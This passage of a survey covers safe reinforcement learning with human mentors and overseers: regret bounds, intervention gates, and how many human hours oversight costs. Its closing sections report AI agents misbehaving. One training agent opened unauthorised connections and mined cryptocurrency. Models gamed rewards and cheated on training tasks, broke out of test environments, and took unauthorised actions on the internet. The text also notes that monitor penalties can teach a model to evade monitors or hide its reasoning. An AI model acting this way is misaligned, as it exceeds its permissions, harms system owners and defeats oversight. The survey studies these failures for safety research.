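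$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. An agent that survives each round with probability 99.9% has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, yet its average loss of 0.001 looks excellent by the usual standard. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, rather than average regret, to go to zero.

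The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It has to learn from the mentor's answers, so those answers must tell it something about new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If the agent does in situation $x$ what the mentor would do in a similar situation $x'$, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

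### Why occasional help can fail

The first result is that an algorithm's worst-case regret goes to 1 as runs get longer if the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero. In the worst case, then, an agent on a long enough run is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

For the proof, Plaut and colleagues draw inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divide this range into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, chosen independently of the other sections. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but falls to $1-L/(2f)$ in the middle. The payoffs change gradually, so local generalisation holds, but knowing the right action in one section does not help predict it in another.

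With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, an agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections without a question. It has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in half of them. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, so the agent's chance of surviving 450,000 of them is about 1 in 77,000.

The construction needs more sections than the agent has questions, because otherwise the agent could ask once in each. It also needs far fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would survive with a probability of about 88% even if it guessed every time. In long enough runs, some number of sections always meets both conditions, unless the agent keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds.

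### When the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn

This mentor follows an unlimited number of unrelated rules. The second result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. VC dimension is one measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Policies of the form "brake if the gap is under $k$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy brakes for a large gap but not for a smaller one. The mentor policies in the negative result have a VC dimension of $f$, which grows without limit.

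If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated in a few places, the regret and the share of rounds with a question both go to zero. The same holds for inputs chosen by an adversary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of the same kind. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies. In randomly chosen rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree.
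2. In other rounds it draws a policy according to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
3. If the records show the mentor taking that action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. For one-dimensional inputs, the number of mistakes grows like $T^{1/3}$ while the risk from each falls like $T^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would involve 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.01% each, or 1% in total. The number of questions grows like $T^{5/6}$, so the agent would ask for help in 100,000 rounds, a tenth of the total.

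The designers set the thresholds for a planned length $T$. Runs planned to be longer have a lower total risk because the agent is stricter about what counts as similar, but the risk does not shrink as a single run goes on.

### Earning reward without resets

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that has to earn reward in a world with irreversible moves, unlimited states and no resets. It measures regret, the difference between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent immediately enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the regret is close to the full $T$.

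The proof has three steps and starts from any standard learner that is told the right answer after every round. First, the learner is modified to learn only from a random sample of $k$ of the $T$ rounds, which multiplies the bound on its mistakes by $T/k$. Second, it is given the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations. The third step proves, without changing the algorithm further, that its regret in reward is at most about $T$ times its total excess risk in the catastrophe model. If that risk goes to zero, the average loss of reward per step does too.

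The proof of the last step splits the lost reward into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent visits, and the other from visiting worse states. The second part is harder to limit, but the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour satisfies the safety bound for every allowed payoff function at once. Some of these functions measure the chance of moving into a particular set of states, so the states the agent visits must stay close to those the mentor would have visited.

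The algorithm doesn't use the rewards either, so it earns reward only by acting like the mentor and has no mechanism for doing better than the mentor.

### An advisor the agent can surpass

Kosoy's earlier method, delegative reinforcement learning, does allow the agent to surpass its advisor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At every step it can act or let the advisor act. Kosoy calls an advisor sane if it never permanently lowers the reward still obtainable and, in every state, has at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. In the two-state example, one delegation is enough to identify the world, because a sane advisor takes $a$ in one world and $b$ in the other.

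The agent regularly draws a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, and delegates to the advisor if, under at least one remaining hypothesis, the advisor would never take the planned action. Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ so that the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead increases the number of delegations only about tenfold and cuts the average loss to a tenth. Kosoy measures this loss against the best possible policy, so a safe but mediocre advisor is good enough.

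In exchange, the true world must be on the list of hypotheses and have a finite number of states. The bound on regret also grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so a longer list gives a weaker guarantee.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider an infinite list of world-models, which can include every computable one. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It may ask the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and it always asks when every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, its policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

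The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not happened yet and that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory. Nobody has to know in advance what the event is. With at least the following probability, the agent never causes it for the first time:

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially assigns to the true model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Before $E$ happens, the agent's observations are equally likely under both models, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always takes the second model into account, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks for help.

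The pessimism required can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 0.001, keeping the probability of causing $E$ below 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999995.

Cohen and Hutter's results on reward assume only that the agent considers the mentor's policy possible. Safety also requires a mentor who would not cause the catastrophe, but the mentor does not have to recognise danger, unlike the person who trains a Blocker. They note that people might fail to spot a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, yet can be trusted never to carry it out. The agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models.

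Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss, $-M$, possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of the large loss. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also for random stretches that become rarer over time. They prove that the agent competes with the best of several mentors, and give a rate at which it catches up. They also prove that simple kinds of events can happen for the first time only while a mentor is acting.

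Catching up is slow. With $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem's schedule still has a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and the share falls to 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

A practical version would have to replace the ideal predictor with a learned one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves, for tasks of limited length, that this replacement doesn't change whether the agent defers if the ideal value is more than $(M+1)b+\zeta$ from the threshold. Here $b$ bounds the error in the predicted probabilities and $\zeta$ bounds the error in planning. With $M=10$, $b=0.05$ and perfect planning, the margin is 0.55. A larger imagined loss makes the agent more cautious but also magnifies the predictor's errors.

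### What EGPO's bound is worth

For EGPO, the driving method with a trained network as the expert, Peng and colleagues prove this limit on failures during training:

$$\hat V \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

- $\hat V$ is the expected number of failures while agent and expert share control, with later failures discounted by $\gamma$.
- $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance, in any state, that the expert's own action leads straight to an unsafe state.
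- $\eta$ is the gate's threshold. The expert takes over if its policy gives the agent's proposed action a value below $\eta$.
- $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate lets through in any state.

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the expert alone has at most 0.1 discounted failures. With $\eta=0.05$ and $K=1$, the bracket is $1+20+99=120$, so the bound for shared control is 12. Failing at every step would give a discounted total of 100, so the bound allows failures on roughly one step in eight. EGPO's collisions during training were close to zero, so the bound is nearly useless as a prediction. A gate ten times as strict would lower the bound only to 10.2 if $K$ stayed the same.

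If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the same assumptions give a much better bound. An expert that picks unsafe actions at most 0.1% of the time cannot give any of them a probability of 5%, so the gate stops them all. Failures can then happen only when the expert is acting, and the bound is 0.1.

The proof has a gap when actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are in the driving experiments. Unsafe actions that pass the gate cover an area of at most $\varepsilon/\eta=0.02$ in the action space. The proof uses this area as an upper bound on the probability that the agent picks one of them, which is valid only if the agent's probability density never exceeds 1. An agent that concentrated all its choices in that area would pick an unsafe action every time.

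The theorem also assumes that the expert is equally reliable in every state, including states where the agent has already made a crash unavoidable. Weaker experts did lead to more collisions during training, which matches the direction of the theorem's prediction.

### A backup that is safe from the start

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, need a backup policy that is safe only from the starting state. In their method, SAILR, a safety critic $\bar Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted chance of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ and the backup policy acts from then on. The backup takes over if the agent's action is riskier than its own by more than $\eta$:

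$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\text{backup}) > \eta$$

Recovery RL compares the risk itself with a threshold, so it can intervene even when the recovery policy is no safer. SAILR leaves the agent in control in such cases. Whatever the agent's policy, the risk during training is at most

$$\bar Q(s_0,\text{backup})+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\sigma$ measures how far the critic can underestimate risk from one step to the next. With a perfect critic and $\eta=0$, even a reckless agent is as safe as the backup.

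With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.0001 can add as much as one percentage point of risk, and a threshold of 0.01 can add as much as 100, which leaves no guarantee. If the critic's estimates can be wrong by $\delta$, $\sigma$ rises by up to $1.99\,\delta$. Keeping this extra risk under one percentage point therefore requires estimates accurate to about 0.00005. The learned critics tested on robots are far less accurate than that.

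SAILR also bounds the risk of the finished policy when it runs without the backup. During training, each takeover ends the episode for the agent with a reward of −1, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train the agent. If the agent comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible return on this modified task, its risk when acting alone exceeds the training bound by at most $\epsilon$. The agent may miss good strategies that pass through situations where the backup would take over. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes that standard methods had.

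### A mentor who is safe and always there

A guarantee relative to the mentor ensures safety only if the mentor is safe. The person who drove alone in the H-DSAC study had 23 collisions in 50,000 steps. If each collision were a catastrophe, a driver with that collision rate would have about a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing 50,000 steps without one. The agent's regret could never exceed that probability, so even an agent that crashed immediately would satisfy the theorem. Plaut and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that if no nearly always safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

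The proofs also assume that the mentor is a fixed policy that responds equally well whenever the agent asks, although the people in *Q-OIL* did worse when they took over partway through an attempt. All of these models assume that the environment pauses until the mentor answers.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what an agent can do without a mentor. In each round, the agent can abstain for a reward of 0, or act for a reward of at most 1 but possibly a huge loss. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm, even a cautious one, can guarantee that its average loss shrinks, because the agent must act to find out whether acting is always good or disastrous.

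Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs and abstains elsewhere. Its average loss goes to zero if the inputs all come from one fixed distribution. This result assumes that abstaining is safe, which is not true for a car in the fast lane.

### Similar situations and unfamiliar ones

Whether local generalisation holds depends on how the agent represents its situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a representation based on size alone would violate the assumption, and one that satisfied it would have to place the two spots far apart. Physical risks often change this abruptly. If moving one centimetre takes a robot from safety to certain destruction, $L$ is at least 100 per metre, and the bound on regret grows in proportion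 to $L$.

The number of dimensions matters even more, because the agent has to ask about every region of the space it visits. The table uses the formula from the 2025 extension, without constant factors.

| Dimensions of the input | Rounds with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run needed to bring this down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ rounds |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ rounds |
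| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ rounds |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ rounds |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the agent would practically never stop asking for help unless it had a far more compact representation of the image. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, so that the mentor would have many fewer questions to answer.

The agent also has to measure, without error, how far a new situation is from its earlier experience. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Shithil and Liu's filter, for example, missed many more unsafe attempts once the surroundings changed. In the theorem, a mistake does little harm because the agent acts by itself only near a situation where the mentor showed the same action. If the detector wrongly identifies such a situation as close, nothing limits the harm, and a single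 mistake can be catastrophic.

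## What the help costs in human hours, and whether it scales

Real overseers get tired and their hours cost money, unlike the mentor in these proofs, who answers every question without tiring. Saunders and colleagues, who trained a classifier called the Blocker to take over from a human overseer, also worked out how much human time their method would need on harder tasks.

### A formula for the overseer's hours

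The overseer has to label enough of the agent's actions to train the Blocker. If each label takes $t_{\text{human}}$ seconds and the training set needs $N_{\text{all}}$ labelled actions, the total time is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}}.$$

Most of these actions are harmless, but the Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, $N_{\text{cat}}$. Let $\rho$ be the number of actions that the overseer has to watch for each catastrophic one. Then $N_{\text{all}} = \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$, and

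$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds on average, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. The human labeling time was therefore $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The time per label can't fall much below 0.1 seconds, because people don't react faster than that. The number of examples depends on how hard the danger is to recognise, and the danger in Pong was very easy to recognise. The ratio $\rho$ depends on the agent. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to stay away from the forbidden zone, and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with this agent, labelling would have taken $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9.6$ million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

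It therefore takes more human hours to train an overseer for a safer agent. This makes it harder to combine the methods in the earlier sections, because when demonstrations give the agent a safer start, the person training the Blocker waits much longer for each example of a mistake. The Blocker may still be necessary, since an agent that acted safely in one environment may not do so in the next.

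Human oversight also takes more hours when the danger is hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves between rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would need about 2.5 years to watch them without a break, or more than 12 years of full-time work. They conclude that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments such as Minecraft.

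The formula covers the time to collect the examples but not the time to check that the Blocker works. For a run with 10,000 attempted catastrophes, that check requires about 585,000 attempts without a miss. In Pong, a program can detect misses from the paddle's position. If a person had to look for them, the same formula would give about 2.5 years at the early rate of attempts and almost 1,500 years at the later rate.

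### Seeing more danger per hour

One way to reduce the human hours needed is to make the agent attempt more catastrophes while the overseer is watching. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first or have learned in a simulator to seek out catastrophes. This reverses the usual advice about safe exploration, and it is safe only if the overseer blocks every attempt.

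Staged failures have the same effect on the formula. If half of the labelled actions are catastrophic, $\rho$ is 2 and the labels for Pong take just over three minutes. Most of the human time then goes into setting up the failures.

The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, if a program can reliably call them back, for instance when the agent is about to enter a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. If the environment can pause, the system could hold any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar until a person has time to judge it, so nobody would have to be on call.

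Reusing the Blocker on other agents spreads the cost. Over ten agents, 4.4 hours of labelling comes to less than half an hour each.

### Time at the controls and time spent watching

Studies of takeovers usually report the share of steps under human control. This figure leaves out most of the work, because the overseer also has to watch all the other steps to know when to take over. In HACO, a person drove for about 14 minutes but had to stay attentive for 50.

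*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of human effort. A simulated robot arm picked up a window panel by suction and fitted it into an opening with 2 mm to spare on each side. An operator recorded 50 demonstrations, then supervised three hours of training, taking over when the panel jammed or the suction became unstable. The system recorded the time of every takeover and added up the minutes.

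The panel started on a rack in one version of the task and in a random position on the ground in a harder version. Each cell gives the minutes of takeover during training and the success rate of the finished policy.

| Training method | Panel on a rack | Panel on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12 min, 100% | 15 min, 100% |
| Full method without a warm-up | 40 min, 90% | 28 min, 89% |
| HIL-SERL | 20 min, 92% | 26 min, 82% |
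| Full method without takeovers | 0 min, 87% | 0 min, 76% |

During the warm-up, the robot acts for 10,000 steps (about 17 minutes) without changing its policy. The first updates can then use the robot's own experience as well as the demonstrations. On the rack task, the warm-up cut the takeover time by more than two thirds.

Jin and colleagues report 12 to 15 minutes of supervision, counting only time at the controls. The operator watched the camera images to decide when to step in, so someone had to be present for the full three hours, 12 to 15 times as long. In the rack task, the intervention rate fell from about 25% to near zero within half an hour. But even a constant 25% would account for only 7.5 of the 12 minutes by then, so the operator must have kept stepping in later.

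The total also combines takeovers that prevented a failure with takeovers in which the operator deliberately put the robot in a rare situation to give it practice. Each method had only one training session, all with the same operator. Jin and colleagues explain that in repeated sessions, changes in the operator's fatigue and timing would have been hard to separate from the randomness of training. But the operator's condition affects a single session too, so part of the difference between 12 and 20 minutes may not be due to the methods. Jin and colleagues measured success and human effort, but not violations during training.

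Stepping in less often may save attention, but it can make the agent perform worse. When Li, Peng and Zhou asked their HACO drivers to take over less often but for longer, the resulting agent completed 40% of test episodes, compared with 83% when people took over more often and more briefly. Some of these tests had only one run.

### Resets, recordings and calibration

HIL-SERL also requires human work before training begins. Luo and colleagues steer the robot through successes and failures to train the image classifier that gives the reward. This takes about five minutes, or longer if the classifier makes mistakes.

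Someone or something also has to put the objects back after each attempt. In some tasks a scripted robot movement does this, but in others, such as picking up a USB cable and plugging it in, a person does it by hand. If each attempt and its reset together took 20 seconds, the 2.5 hours of training on the USB task would require 450 resets. The person has to stay to do them even when the robot no longer needs takeovers.

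Even when the interventions are automated, people still have other work to do, such as marking each success by hand in AutoSERL. For SEVI, Shithil and Liu first recorded 50 demonstrations, 200 recoveries from near-failure and 100 calibration runs, half of them failures. If every recording lasted the full 12 seconds of an attempt, these would add up to 70 minutes of robot movement. That total excludes the failures used to train the safety critic and the time needed to set up each run and label what went wrong.

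The table compares the main kinds of help. For the window task, it gives the results of the full method.

| Method | Human work | Continuous attention? | Skill needed | Reuse | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker in Pong, Saunders and colleagues | 4.4 hours of labelling | Only while labelling | Recognising the danger | Worked on other agents | No catastrophes, compared with over 10,000 |
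| HACO, Li, Peng and Zhou | 50 minutes | Yes | Driving | Recordings only | 30 collisions, compared with about 2,770 |
| HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours, plus 20 to 30 demonstrations | Yes | Steering a robot arm | Demonstrations and reward classifier, for the same task | 100% success, compared with 49.7% for imitation |
| SEVI on the USB task, Shithil and Liu | 350 recordings, plus failures for the critic | Not for interventions | Steering a robot arm out of trouble | Same recovery policy and thresholds in every session | 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 56 |
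| AutoSERL, Liu and colleagues | One demonstration, and a mark for each success | To mark successes | One good demonstration | While the objects stay in place | Trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks |
| Window assembly, Jin and colleagues | 3 hours, plus 50 demonstrations | Yes | Skilled remote control | Demonstrations shared by all methods | 100% success, compared with 87% and 76% without takeovers |

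Only three of the six rows include a violation count. In the other three, an hour of human attention clearly produced a better robot, but the studies don't show how much harm it prevented. The Blocker is the only method whose human hours stay fixed however long training lasts, provided the first hours of labelling were enough. With takeovers, a task that takes ten times as long to learn can require ten times as much watching.

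### Tired and bored overseers

Researchers often mention fatigue but rarely measure it. Li, Peng and Zhou warn that an exhausted overseer gives wrong or late corrections, and their participants rested for at least three hours after each session of about an hour. Liu and colleagues cite tiredness and uneven response times as reasons to replace human overseers. Neither study tested whether people supervised worse as a session went on.

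Psychologists have studied the problem in other settings since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for target objects, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

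These results imply that a safer learner is even harder to oversee. An overseer watching the careful Pong agent would see an attempted catastrophe only once every 22 hours, or roughly once in three working days. Supervising a robot differs from searching images, and a dangerous movement may be easier to notice. But a person who missed only 1% of such events would still have a miss rate nearly 2,000 times the one in 195,000 calculated above.

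### One person overseeing many robots

If a robot needs help only a small part of the time, one person could help several robots. Ryan Hoque and colleagues studied this arrangement in 2022 and called it interactive fleet learning. Their method, Fleet-DAgger, assigns the available people to the robots that need help most urgently, and all the robots learn from the corrections. In simulations with 100 robots, it earned up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the methods they compared it with. They also tested it on a block-pushing task with four real robot arms and two remote operators. In 2023, Gaurav Datta and colleagues extended the approach to operators who solve the same task in different ways.

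This measure of success rewards saving human time rather than avoiding violations, and a robot in danger may have to wait for help. Suppose one person oversees ten robots and each needs help 6.7% of the time, as the robot in the rack task did. If their problems occur independently, two or more robots need help at once about 14% of the time. Early in training, when each needs help 25% of the time, this rises to 76%. Starting the robots at different times would spread out the early demand for help.

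Sharing one overseer among several robots also requires a program that alerts the overseer to problems, since nobody can watch ten robots closely. This arrangement therefore suits robots that can safely stop and wait for help.

### Harmful actions while language models learn

A language-model agent is a large language model that can run commands, edit files or use websites. In reinforcement learning, its state is the text so far, each command is an action, and the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model has already learned from huge amounts of text and recorded examples of such tasks, so its first actions are far from random. Harmful commands are therefore rare, and a person would have to read a great many harmless ones to find them. This means that $\rho$ in the formula is very large from the start.

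*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, a programming agent from Alibaba. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

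The logs showed that the agent had issued the commands itself. It had opened an unauthorised remote connection to an outside address and used some of the processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the tasks or needed to complete them. The training curves had not revealed the problem. The firewall's timestamps matched the agent's logs, which is good evidence that the agent was responsible, but the account omits the number of episodes involved, so it gives no violation rate.

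The team responded with the same kinds of data that robotics researchers use. They built tasks with hidden security hazards, such as a coding job that gives the agent an incentive to change protected system files. For later training, they produced demonstrations of how to complete these tasks without violations. The account of the incident does not report whether later training runs had fewer violations.

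### What developers do during training

Developers of the largest models automate much of the monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has been building tools to monitor reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model whose tendency to cheat on its training tasks went unnoticed until late in training. The first tools were a handful of classifiers, which later grew into an automated review of all training tasks before and during each run.

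In the summer of 2026, after its models had gained access to real systems during tests, the company stopped training unreleased models on its higher-risk tasks for several weeks. It then added a classifier to those tasks, based on one it had built to stop models from breaking out of test environments. Most training has resumed, but some high-risk tasks remain on hold until a person reviews them, and others until there is a better classifier.

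Anthropic changed the classifier for training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. The Pong agent, by contrast, received a penalty for every blocked action. A language model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags its output might learn to avoid being flagged instead of behaving better, much as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker. Similarly, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, because doing so could teach them to hide their actual reasoning.

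People can also inspect the training tasks instead of the agent's actions, so that one review covers every episode of a task. Anthropic suspects that tasks that allow or require cheating contribute heavily to harmful behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which models had cheated or could have done so. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

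In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. By that spring, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and human time was still the bottleneck because people had to decide on each task that the monitoring tools flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

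When a check comes too late, developers can go back to an earlier version of the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, discarding three days of training after the model had begun to game its rewards. Restoring the old weights removes what the model has learned since then, but it can't undo any harm the model has already caused, such as breaking into someone's server.

### Evaluation and everyday use

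Most incidents that companies have reported happened outside training, in tests or in daily work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were not learning at the time, but the incidents show what a capable agent can do when the barrier around it fails, and training environments depend on similar barriers.

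The review of these tests covered more than 141,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, one person would need 23,500 hours to read them all, or about 13 years of full-time work.

Anthropic now uses a classifier that works much like the Blocker in its own cybersecurity tests. When a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier stops the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately included internet access. Anthropic now excludes internet access from its cybersecurity tests by default and asks its testing partners to do the same. This protects outside websites without anyone having to recognise a dangerous command, but tests run this way can't show how a model behaves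 on the live internet.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during everyday use by a limited group inside the company, in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access. It monitored whole sequences because steps that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful result.

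### Why automatic monitoring still takes human time

A monitor that only flags actions needs people to judge the flags. Suppose an agent issues ten million commands during training, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about 10,000 false alarms. At two minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 340 hours. That is far less work than reading ten million commands, but fewer than 1% of the flags are real. If reviewers missed 30% of the real ones, as people did in the image searches with rare targets, they would overlook about 28 harmful commands, in addition to the 5 the monitor missed, and recognise only about 67 of the 100.

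Better monitors raise fewer false alarms, but they need computing power. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company has shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. It also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement-learning runs until it has better safeguards.

If the system blocks a command first and asks a person afterwards, a tired reviewer does less harm, because the dangerous command never ran. But the agent loses training when the monitor blocks harmless commands. In the example, the monitor would block about 10,000 of them, and if each block ended the task, the agent could lose up to 10,000 attempts in which it had done nothing wrong.
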